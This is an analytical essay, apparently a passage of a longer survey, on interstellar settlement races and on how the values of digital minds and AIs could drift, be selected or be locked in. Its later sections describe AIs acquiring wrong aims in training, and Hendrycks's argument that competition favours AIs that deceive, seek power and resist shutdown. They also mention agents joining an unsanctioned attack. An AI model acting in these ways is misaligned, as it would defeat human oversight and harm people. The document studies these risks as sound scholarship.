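Hanson calculates that a slower second wave of settlers from the same origin would still cover about half the volume of the first if it moved 79% as fast, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. He admits that he has mostly left out such waves, along with any coordination among colonies.

Hanson's later account of life about a million years from now, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), gives a larger role to settlers who stay behind. It assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need to conquer it. If the frontier settlers left a few people at each star, or at only a few stars, those people could fill the region and hold it indefinitely. Competition at the frontier would select only weakly against leaving them there. The regions behind the frontier could therefore be rich and lively, and their character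 would depend on what the frontier settlers happened to leave behind.

Hanson also writes that a strong government could prevent the race, and make settlement as slow as it liked, if it lasted a million years and kept every settler's values much the same. He thinks the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can overrun anyone who leaves early against the rules. Once growth at home slows, the fastest settlers can get too far away for anyone to threaten or reward them.

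He gives at least a 5% chance that his scenario's assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

### How many generations selection would get

Selection needs many generations to produce Hanson's frontier. A lineage that crossed our galaxy in steps of 10 light-years would go through about 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could instead fly straight to their targets, because a long trip between galaxies differs from a short one mainly in how long the probe coasts. One generation of replicators could reach the other galaxies, and a second or third could reach nearly every star in them. That would leave very few generations for values to drift towards pure expansion.

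The disagreement is partly about engineering. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one trip, while Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires seeds that can cross billions. If dust or decay makes long trips impossible, settlers will have to stop often, and selection will have many more chances to act.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that selection would still have little effect on what eventually happened to the universe. A civilisation that wanted to create happy lives could spread just as hard as a neighbour that only wanted to spread, and turn to happy lives only once the frontier had moved on. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this later change, but these would be tiny compared with the other data and equipment on board. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over 10 billion light-years,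 which would matter less than chance differences in the positions of stars.

In an endless universe, even that penalty would eventually leave the spreaders with nearly everything. But only a limited part of our universe is within reach, so the race would end long before the penalty mattered. As the reachable stars filled up, the happier civilisation would also have less and less reason to use resources to expand faster, because little would be left to settle.

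This plan depends on probes keeping their original instructions through a very long period of pure expansion. Shulman thinks this is much easier for computers than for animals, because a computer can store several copies of its instructions and compare them. If each copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies is wrong about three times in a trillion.

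A machine built from correct instructions can still be faulty. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that any self-copying system built from parts of limited accuracy can suffer runaway errors. Suppose each generation of factories has a 0.1% chance of a fatal defect. That risk hardly matters over two generations, but a single line of factories would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. The paper suggests that designers would therefore limit the number of probe generations, and that each civilisation's probes might occupy only a small sphere of space. Such errors would threaten Hanson's many-step frontier much more than a plan with two or three steps, although a lineage with surplus seeds could replace its failures.

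### How much a race would burn

Even without selection, rival groups might waste enormous resources trying to get ahead of each other. Sandberg considers very advanced settlers who can turn matter completely into energy. If they make a fraction f of their mass into probes and use the rest as fuel, the probes travel at

v = c × √(1 − f²)

Probes reach 87% of light speed if settlers put half the mass into them, and 99.5% if settlers put in a tenth. The second choice makes the probes 15% faster but leaves the settlers with only a fifth as many.

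If two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's actions, the richer one wins because it can match every launch with a slightly faster probe. To win, a poorer group needs surprise. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group heads for a target 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed and expects to arrive in 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of light speed at first. But if the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years seizing nearby stars, it can use their resources to launch much faster probes and arrive first, after as little as 214 years.

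The race could also continue long after the first launch, because groups would still have a reason to spend on faster probes. A probe at 99% of light speed takes about 101 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light-years away, ignoring the expansion of space. A probe at 99.9% could leave 900,000 years later and still arrive first.

Sandberg nevertheless concludes that, to travel faster, settlers would use up only a very small part of what they could reach. Dust and radiation set a top speed, beyond which more fuel would not help. The region that settlers must strip for fuel is also small, because its radius grows only with the cube root of the energy they need. To give each probe 100 million times as much energy, they would need a region 464 times as wide.

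He allows for two exceptions. Settlers might have to cross a region so dangerous that only a vast number of probes would give them a chance, or two groups might both be traveling at top speed. In the second case, each extra probe is another chance to arrive first by luck, so a group could put any amount of resources into probes. Such a race looks like the most plausible way for something like Hanson's wildfire to happen without thousands of generations.

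Distance also makes it hard to change the rules later. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilisation expands at more than 26% of light speed, signals from most of its final volume will never be able to reach the home galaxy. Sandberg warns that settlers who leave without good ground rules could therefore waste a great deal, even if travel takes few resources. Using resources too early could be especially wasteful, since energy can support far more computation once the universe is colder, and he puts the possible loss at a factor of 10^30.

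### Who would want to leave

Selection could favour expansion before anyone leaves Earth. A thrifty minority, human or digital, could come to own nearly everything within a few centuries, as in the savings example from the section on wages and ownership. Those who could afford the first launchers might then be much keener on growth than the average person today, unless lock-in had already fixed people's values.

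A second filter is who chooses to go. If only one person in a million wants to settle other galaxies, all the settlers will come from that minority. Armstrong and Sandberg name several groups that might go, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups and utilitarians who want to create value across the universe. Criminals and oppressed minorities might leave to escape. Everyone would stay only if every group with the means to leave lacked the motive or was stopped.

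Stopping others from settling space might itself require expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government could send "police probes" ahead to prevent anyone from settling, and keep them there without using the stars for anything else. It might do the same out of fear of aliens, even if the aliens also preferred an empty universe. So a civilisation that dislikes expansion could still control billions of galaxies. That weakens the argument that only people who love growth would take over, because cautious people would have a reason to expand just as early.

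### Bodies, machines and stored minds

Hanson's model does not depend on what settlers are made of. A seed could contain a human crew, frozen embryos, an emulation or a simple robot, and the fastest lineage would still occupy the leading edge of settlement. But Hanson thinks the travellers are unlikely to be human, and in his 2008 account he expects a seed between a pollen grain and a battleship in size and rules out a giant starship with a human crew. Shulman's reply also works less well for living passengers. Instructions to create happy people later weigh almost nothing, but a lineage that insisted on carrying living people would lose badly to one that carried data.

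Biological humans could compete by sending machines to claim territory for them. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) argues that almost any motive would lead an intelligent species to launch a self-copying probe if it could, though it notes that the species might worry about losing control. Armstrong and Sandberg treat such a project as something humanity could do. They do not assume that the replicator's intelligence would run on a computer, and mention programmed cells and modified animal brains as alternatives.

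Humans would find machines around other stars much harder to control than a robot mine on Earth. A machine 10 light-years away that asks for instructions waits 20 years for an answer, and a machine in a distant galaxy may never receive one. Its makers would have to let it handle surprises, rivals and repairs by itself. They could give it a simple task, such as building solar collectors, guarding the system and waiting for humans. But a machine that can defend a star for a million years without help starts to resemble a digital mind with aims of its own. The distinction between human owners with mindless machines and independent digital settlers, fairly clear on Earth, therefore becomes less clear with distance.

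Digital minds might also have a reason to stay at home. In *h+* magazine, *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* points out that a mind running a million times faster than a human would wait 20 million subjective years for a reply from a ship 10 light-years away. According to the article, such minds would gather in centres a few hundred metres across, in the deep ocean. The delay would matter to minds that want to stay in touch with everyone else, but it would not deter one that wanted another star's energy or wanted to get away. A stored copy would also experience no delay on the journey.

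Sending digital settlers would still take far fewer resources, at least early on, though the gap would shrink as technology improved. If matter could be converted completely into energy, as in Sandberg's scenario, one solar system's worth of mass could send more than 5,000 tons to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. Around 700 tons would be left at each star after braking with a perfect rocket, enough for a small crew if the shielding were light. A civilisation with those resources could send biological humans, though perhaps not as quickly as its rivals sent data.

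Digital minds' earlier start matters most if they compete with humans from the same solar system. A fast-growing digital population could be ready to launch thousands of years before a slow-growing human one, unless the humans used self-building machines to keep up. Humans who set out late might find each star already occupied, and on Hanson's assumptions they would lack the resources to take it.

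Digital settlers would also copy themselves more faithfully. A 420-year trip is about 14 human generations. If 85% of each generation kept the founders' commitments, as among the Amish, and nobody who gave them up returned to them, about 10% of the people who arrived would still hold them. A stored mind would arrive with the values it had at launch, and might pass them on almost unchanged to its copies at the next star. Faithful copying would leave less variation for the selection Hanson describes, but it would preserve a founder's wishes whether they were to use up every star or to leave most of them alone.

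## Change of values in digital minds and in human descendants

Digital settlers could carry a founder's values to other stars almost unchanged, whereas human settlers' values would probably change over the generations of the journey. Hanson thinks people give such contrasts too much weight. He argues that every generation gives way to descendants with different values, and that digital minds are descendants too. If he is right, much of what people fear from digital minds would also happen without them, but later.

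### Hanson's argument from descendants

Hanson made the argument as early as 2012, in his comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They had warned that machines might outdo humans at everything and destroy what humans value as a side effect. Hanson quoted the warning with "machines" changed to "descendants", and said the difference mattered little. He returned to the argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias. The version below also draws on his posts on digital minds.

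1. Humans can live by very different cultures, and their cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years.
2. Cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.
4. Even without AI, people's descendants will therefore soon have very different values, and they will be more powerful than the older people still alive.
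5. Digital minds are descendants too, because they take their norms and values from the culture that makes them.
6. For a given amount of economic growth, digital minds would drift about as far as humans.

On one view, digital minds would end up as far from today's values as human descendants would, but sooner. If so, fearing digital minds more than human descendants would be a prejudice.

In this argument, the unit of time for cultural change is one doubling of the economy rather than one year. In debates that Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years. At that rate, a cultural change that takes ten doublings would take about 150 years, and it would take less time if the economy doubled faster.

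| Economy doubles every | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 15 years, as now | 150 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3.6 months, 50 times as fast as now | 3 years |

On this view, if growth continues at today's pace, a human living 150 years from now would be about as strange to us as a digital mind after three years of the fastest growth.

The third premise is hard to combine with Hanson's other forecasts. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects a falling human population to bring innovation to a halt after a bit over half a century's worth of further progress. A stagnant society could still change its values, but only slowly by his measure. A 50-fold acceleration would then require either digital minds or the machine case, in which humans own fast-growing machines that have no aims. Without either, human descendants might take many centuries to change their values as much.

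The fifth premise relies on a broad sense of "descendant". In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape her own and her descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Engineers now give AIs tendencies to express friendship, humour and respect for law, and AIs that help build later AIs will tend to pass these on. He compares opposing AI to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people in space might one day dominate, even though those people would be our own descendants.

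Calling something a descendant doesn't show that we should be content to leave it the world. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment points out that we would delete a computer virus even if we called it our child. Hanson adds that natural selection favours creatures loyal to their descendants, however different, over creatures loyal to their own generation. That may be a good prediction of who survives, but it isn't a reason to welcome them. Bostrom notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than mammals, but its victory would not be good.

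The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the drift of human values seriously, but he argues that if future humans, left alone, would create a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, that would be a reason to influence human values more, not to influence AI less. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't keep future values Greek. Carlsmith replies that our gladness proves little, because almost any being is glad to have been created with its own values, even one that wants as much suffering as possible. He would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of the change. On one traditional view they would, and Aristotle, for example, would come to agree after enough discussion that slavery is wrong.

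### Competition as a cure for cultural drift

Hanson also claims that competition among digital minds could reverse harmful cultural drift. A restaurant can try a new recipe while its neighbours keep the old one, and a better recipe will spread. Norms about status or family are harder to test this way, because someone who breaks them alone may lose her friends. Hanson argues that such norms improve mainly through selection among whole cultures, as those with good norms grow and those with bad norms shrink. Cultures are now less varied than they were a few centuries ago, face weaker selection, and change faster from within, so bad norms can accumulate.

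A simple model shows what a cure would require. Suppose a fraction u of the cities with good norms adopt a harmful norm each year and never drop it. The population of these cities then grows more slowly than that of the others, by s a year. In the long run, the share of people who live under the harmful norm is

u / s, if u is smaller than s

and everyone lives under it if u is larger. If u is 1% and s is 5%, a fifth of the population ends up with the harmful norm. If rich neighbours bail out failing cities, so that s is only 0.5%, the harmful norm takes over completely.

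Speed alone would not help, because if everything in a digital society happened 100 times faster, u and s would both be 100 times larger and u/s would be the same. Hanson therefore compares rates of drift and selection relative to the general rate of change. He sees no reason for digital minds to have a very different natural rate of drift. He thinks variety could fall, because easy communication would push digital minds towards one world culture, or rise, because different groups might manage the transition from biological life differently.

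So his hope rests mainly on stronger selection. If digital minds earned subsistence wages, a culture with bad norms could fail through poverty, disease or war, as human cultures did until a few centuries ago. But selection removes whatever slows a culture's growth, which could include norms such as long holidays or caring for the old. Stronger selection might therefore do more harm than the bad norms it removes.

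It may also come too late. In a related post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that about 70 years' worth of innovation remains before the long pause, and thinks that neither brain emulation nor full human-level AI is likely to arrive by then. A reader replied that 70 years is a very long time, given how closely today's AIs already resemble human intelligence. That objection looks strong for designed AI but weaker for emulations.

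The same reader also objects that a highly competitive digital culture would have no reason to leave usable resources with weak humans. Hanson answers in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that law matters more than shared values. He thinks people are kept from robbing each other less by kindness than by fear of punishment and of becoming the next victims once such seizures are normal. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too much, because these incentives might not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

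### Minds that differ from the start

Designed AIs might differ from us more than any human does. A reader of Hanson's 2012 comment notes that human generations have disagreed about which gods to believe in and which enemies to kill. A disagreement with AIs over whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers would be different in kind.

We can think of the distance between a population's values and ours as

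distance = starting distance + change per doubling × number of doublings

Hanson's claim that digital minds would only reach the same changes in values sooner than human descendants is about how values drift over time. It doesn't account for where an AI's values start. Even before any growth takes place, an AI's aims could be further from ours than human values would drift in ten thousand years.

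Hanson expects AIs to start with values close to human ones, because companies want AIs that fit into jobs and social roles made for humans. Companies will therefore design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, and test them for deception. He points out that children also acquire values through pressure to act as if they had them. Matthew Barnett similarly expects even unaligned AIs to share human social and moral concepts. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be as happy to give such AIs some control of the future as to give it to children who don't share his exact values.

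The main difficulty is that training can give a digital mind the wrong aim even when it produces the right behaviour. *A lot of people want kids*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but most people care about friendship, family and children, and hardly at all about the genes themselves. When contraception allowed people to have sex without having children, they used it.

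An AI tutor could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers reward it whenever a pupil says she understands, and it comes to want the words rather than the understanding. The two go together in an ordinary classroom, so the tutor looks kind and useful. If it later gained enough power, it might rather have a billion machines that say "I understand" than any pupil.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs with human values. Testing has not been reliable enough to settle the matter, since hundreds of agents joined the unsanctioned attack that METR investigated in 2026. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that the relevant values are those of the AIs we are likely to create, not all possible values. Today's AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their aims are unlikely to be random. Designed AIs could start with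 values close to ours or extremely far from them, and Hanson's argument gives little help in finding out which.

The objection mostly fails for emulations. They inherit human values, so they start with almost the same values as humans if the copy is accurate and its makers, unlike Emma's, don't edit it. Hanson still expects a world of emulations to become strange, with no obvious limit on how strange, but this would come from later change, which is what his argument is about.

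### People who live to see the change

If a society changes as much in ten years as it otherwise would in 150, people alive at the start have to live with the result. Hanson accepted this in 2012. When change speeds up and lifespans don't shrink, generations with very different values and powers overlap and have more to fight about. A 60-year-old who lived another 20 years while the economy doubled every year would see 20 doublings, which would take 300 years at today's pace.

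According to Lantz, Aaronson told Hanson that people might accept a very different future if each generation changed by 1%. They would mind the same change much more if it came all at once, partly because they would have little chance to influence whoever replaced them.

Hanson replies that fast change of any kind causes this trouble, so fast-changing human descendants would cause it too. He hopes the older minds could retire and live off their investments, though he admits this is far from assured. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he imagines as much cultural change in a decade as we would now see in a thousand years.

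Biological humans probably could not change their values so fast. With machines, output might double every year, but a child would still take about two decades to grow up. After 20 years, only one new generation would have reached adulthood, raised by people who remember the old world. Adults can change their minds too, but they need time to read, argue and get used to things.

Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that change would not outrun our ability to adapt and, when asked who "we" were, said whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. While those actors are biological humans, slow human learning limits how fast culture changes. If they are digital minds that think 1,000 times faster, they could adapt comfortably to changes too fast for any human to follow. Digital minds would therefore remove a limit that remains when humans merely own fast machines. This gives people alive today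 a reason to fear digital minds in particular, even if the values of human descendants would eventually move just as far from today's.

Emulation might allow some living people to keep up with cultural change, which designed AI would not. A retired judge could have her brain scanned, and her emulation could spend several subjective centuries helping to shape the new culture. Humans who stayed biological would still fall behind, but some of the people overtaking them would be copies of their friends.

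### What humans inherit

Another reply to Hanson is that biology keeps human values within limits. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to him that values such as enjoying happiness underlie the ones that change. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He gave Mowshowitz a long list of other changes, including that people no longer worship their ancestors' gods or defer to their elders as they once did, and that they care more about romance relative to family duty.

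These are large changes, but they may not be large enough for Hanson's purpose. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagined showing a Stone Age hunter two futures. The hunter would find our world baffling, but he would recognise families, love and beauty in it. He would find nothing to care about on a planet of spotless, empty houses maintained by AIs that only wanted to clean.

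Hanson replies that laughter, love, anger and law exist because they serve useful functions, so some version of them should survive in any society that needs those functions. Humans might also lose traits that have no function. This reply works well for traits that help strangers cooperate, but it is much weaker for traits that depend on how humans reproduce. Parents love babies partly because babies die without care, but a copied digital mind starts as an adult and doesn't need that care.

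Bostrom raises a similar doubt about art and play. Some of these activities may have evolved as displays that prove a person's health or intelligence, often to attract mates. Digital minds would not need mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Much of what makes human life enjoyable could then lose its purpose.

Biological limits are not permanent either. People may learn to edit their own genes, and even if they don't, selection could change what humans want. Bostrom suggests that if society and technology stood still, humans might evolve a direct desire for as many descendants as possible, or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Shared biology therefore seems likely to keep human values similar for centuries, but it is far less reliable over a million years.

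Emulations would start with the same inherited dispositions but could lose them quickly. An engineer might delete a worker's wish for children in an afternoon, and the worker's copies would still compete well without it. A designed AI would never have had these dispositions, only what it learned from human culture. Hanson expects AIs to learn a lot from that culture. He thinks they will go on arguing about Plato and Aristotle and will really care who is right. But if they care only because of their training, later training could remove that concern more easily than human culture can remove hunger or fear.

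### Values that never change

The last reply is that digital minds' values might not drift at all, because someone could fix them permanently. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, Karnofsky explains that digital people need not age or die. Whoever sets up their virtual environment could also program it to return the whole community, including the people in it, to an earlier state if a different ruler or religion gained power. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, but notes that the same method could permanently protect human rights.

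Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that a locked-in society could last for billions of years. Its rulers could keep several copies of everything important and use them to undo any change. They might also have less reason to allow change once there was little left to improve in science and technology. But he calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his series on Cold Takes, because he treated it briefly and relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

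Riedel later developed the case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, correct errors in them, and keep copies in many places. An institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings would interrupt it.

A society can preserve a text and still lose the values behind it, because people can reinterpret the text. The wording of the First Amendment's free speech guarantee has not changed since 1791, but judges now read it very differently. A digital society could restart a saved copy of one of its original judges and ask her what she meant. If her answer depended on how the question was worded, the society could try different wordings on a thousand fresh copies. Biological humans cannot do this, however much they want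 to preserve their founders' wishes.

Hanson thinks lasting control over values is probably not feasible. He told Mowshowitz that minds whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished, and that places that block change lose out to places that allow it, so anyone who wanted to stop change would need to control the whole world. He calls people who attempt this "value totalitarians", by analogy with rulers who control all of politics to prevent political change.

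But Hanson also grants in the 2012 comment that total control over values does seem to require AI, although he thinks that conflict between generations depends little on it. So even on his account, lock-in is a danger that biological humans could hardly create by themselves. They could use machines without aims to watch everybody and enforce a constitution, but human rulers would still have to hand over power to successors.

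Emulations and designed AIs would lock in their values in different ways. An emulation's goals are not stored separately from what she has learned, so resetting her values would also erase her learning, as it would in a superorganism. A designed AI might keep its goals in a separate file that others could copy and check, which would let it learn without risking changes to those goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AIs of this kind. But training mixes whatever aims today's AI systems have with everything else they learn, so locking in their values may be about as hard as locking in an emulation's.

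### How competition could wear values away

Other writers fear that digital minds would be unable to keep any values that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom imagines emulations that hire specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. An emulated accountant first outsources her arithmetic to a company that does it better, then her use of language, and finally decisions about her own life. Emulations who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient and lose out to those who don't. The most efficient arrangement might eventually contain no conscious minds, leaving a rich and busy society with nobody to enjoy its wealth.

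In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but endless dull work is the most competitive way to live. He argues that we have no good reason to assume evolution will keep favouring what we value, but he doesn't predict either outcome.

Hanson is more hopeful. He told Mowshowitz that work requires a good deal of play, because workers have to experiment. He also expects a larger economy to support more variety, just as sunlight and nutrients support far more kinds of organisms than one might guess. Mowshowitz pointed out that variety drops sharply wherever humans manage land for their own purposes, as in a wheat field, which is very productive but contains little except wheat.

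Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the idea to designed AIs. As *The Selfish Machine* explains, he relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well the individuals spread, and their successors must inherit the differences. AIs could inherit traits when developers copy or adapt an existing model, and Hendrycks's *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024) adds that they could do so by imitating each other.

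Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has every option the first has, and can also commit crimes that are profitable. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour AIs that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. Once AIs design their successors, changes could come thousands of times an hour, and the least constrained systems would change fastest.

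Rapid change does not by itself mean rapid selection. A company could edit its trading program a thousand times in an hour but would need much longer to learn which edits made money. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for offering only a verbal argument when biologists and economists have plenty of formal models he could have used.

Human choice could also change what selection favours. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that intelligently planned selection need not favour selfish traits, even in a ruthless market. Dog breeders, for example, have long favoured animals that don't bite their owners. The article agrees with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. They disagree largely about how long humans would control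 the selection.

Biological humans face selection too, as the growth of the Amish and the Haredim shows, but it works much more slowly.

### Why both dangers cannot be at full strength

*Darwin's LLMs* notes that selection requires members of a population to differ from one another. If every digital mind were an exact copy of one emulation and stayed that way, they would all have the same values, so competition could not erode those values by favoring minds with different ones.

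If the founders differ, exact copying makes selection faster at first. If one founder in a thousand is happy to live without leisure and her lineage therefore grows faster, her copies could soon make up nearly the whole population, as could those of a few founders eager to copy themselves. Exact copying would then preserve her values, and selection could go no further unless somebody changed.

The values of some digital minds would probably change. Bostrom thinks that checking each copy before it runs could eliminate random errors, but not the changes that come from learning, growing up or combining parts of different minds. To prevent those changes too, a society might have to ban experiments and personal improvement altogether, and it would then do badly against rivals that kept learning.

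Values can therefore be fully preserved only in a society without serious rivals, such as a singleton, and fully eroded only where there are rivals and a steady supply of new variants. Evidence that one condition will hold makes the danger that depends on the other less likely. Someone who fears both dangers can reasonably divide their concern between them, but should not add the two together as though both could fully happen.

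The dangers could still come one after the other, if competition first eliminated everyone who cared about leisure, art or biological humans and the winner then fixed its own values forever. To avoid this, Bostrom suggests changing the rules of competition before it has gone too far. A singleton could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, without banning efficient programs or new ideas. It would still have to choose which lives to subsidise, and a bad choice could last a very long time.

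It would also matter whose values became fixed. Locking in the values of an emulation would preserve one person's idea of a good life, along with her prejudices, while locking in those of a designed AI might preserve goals that arose by accident in training and that no human wanted.
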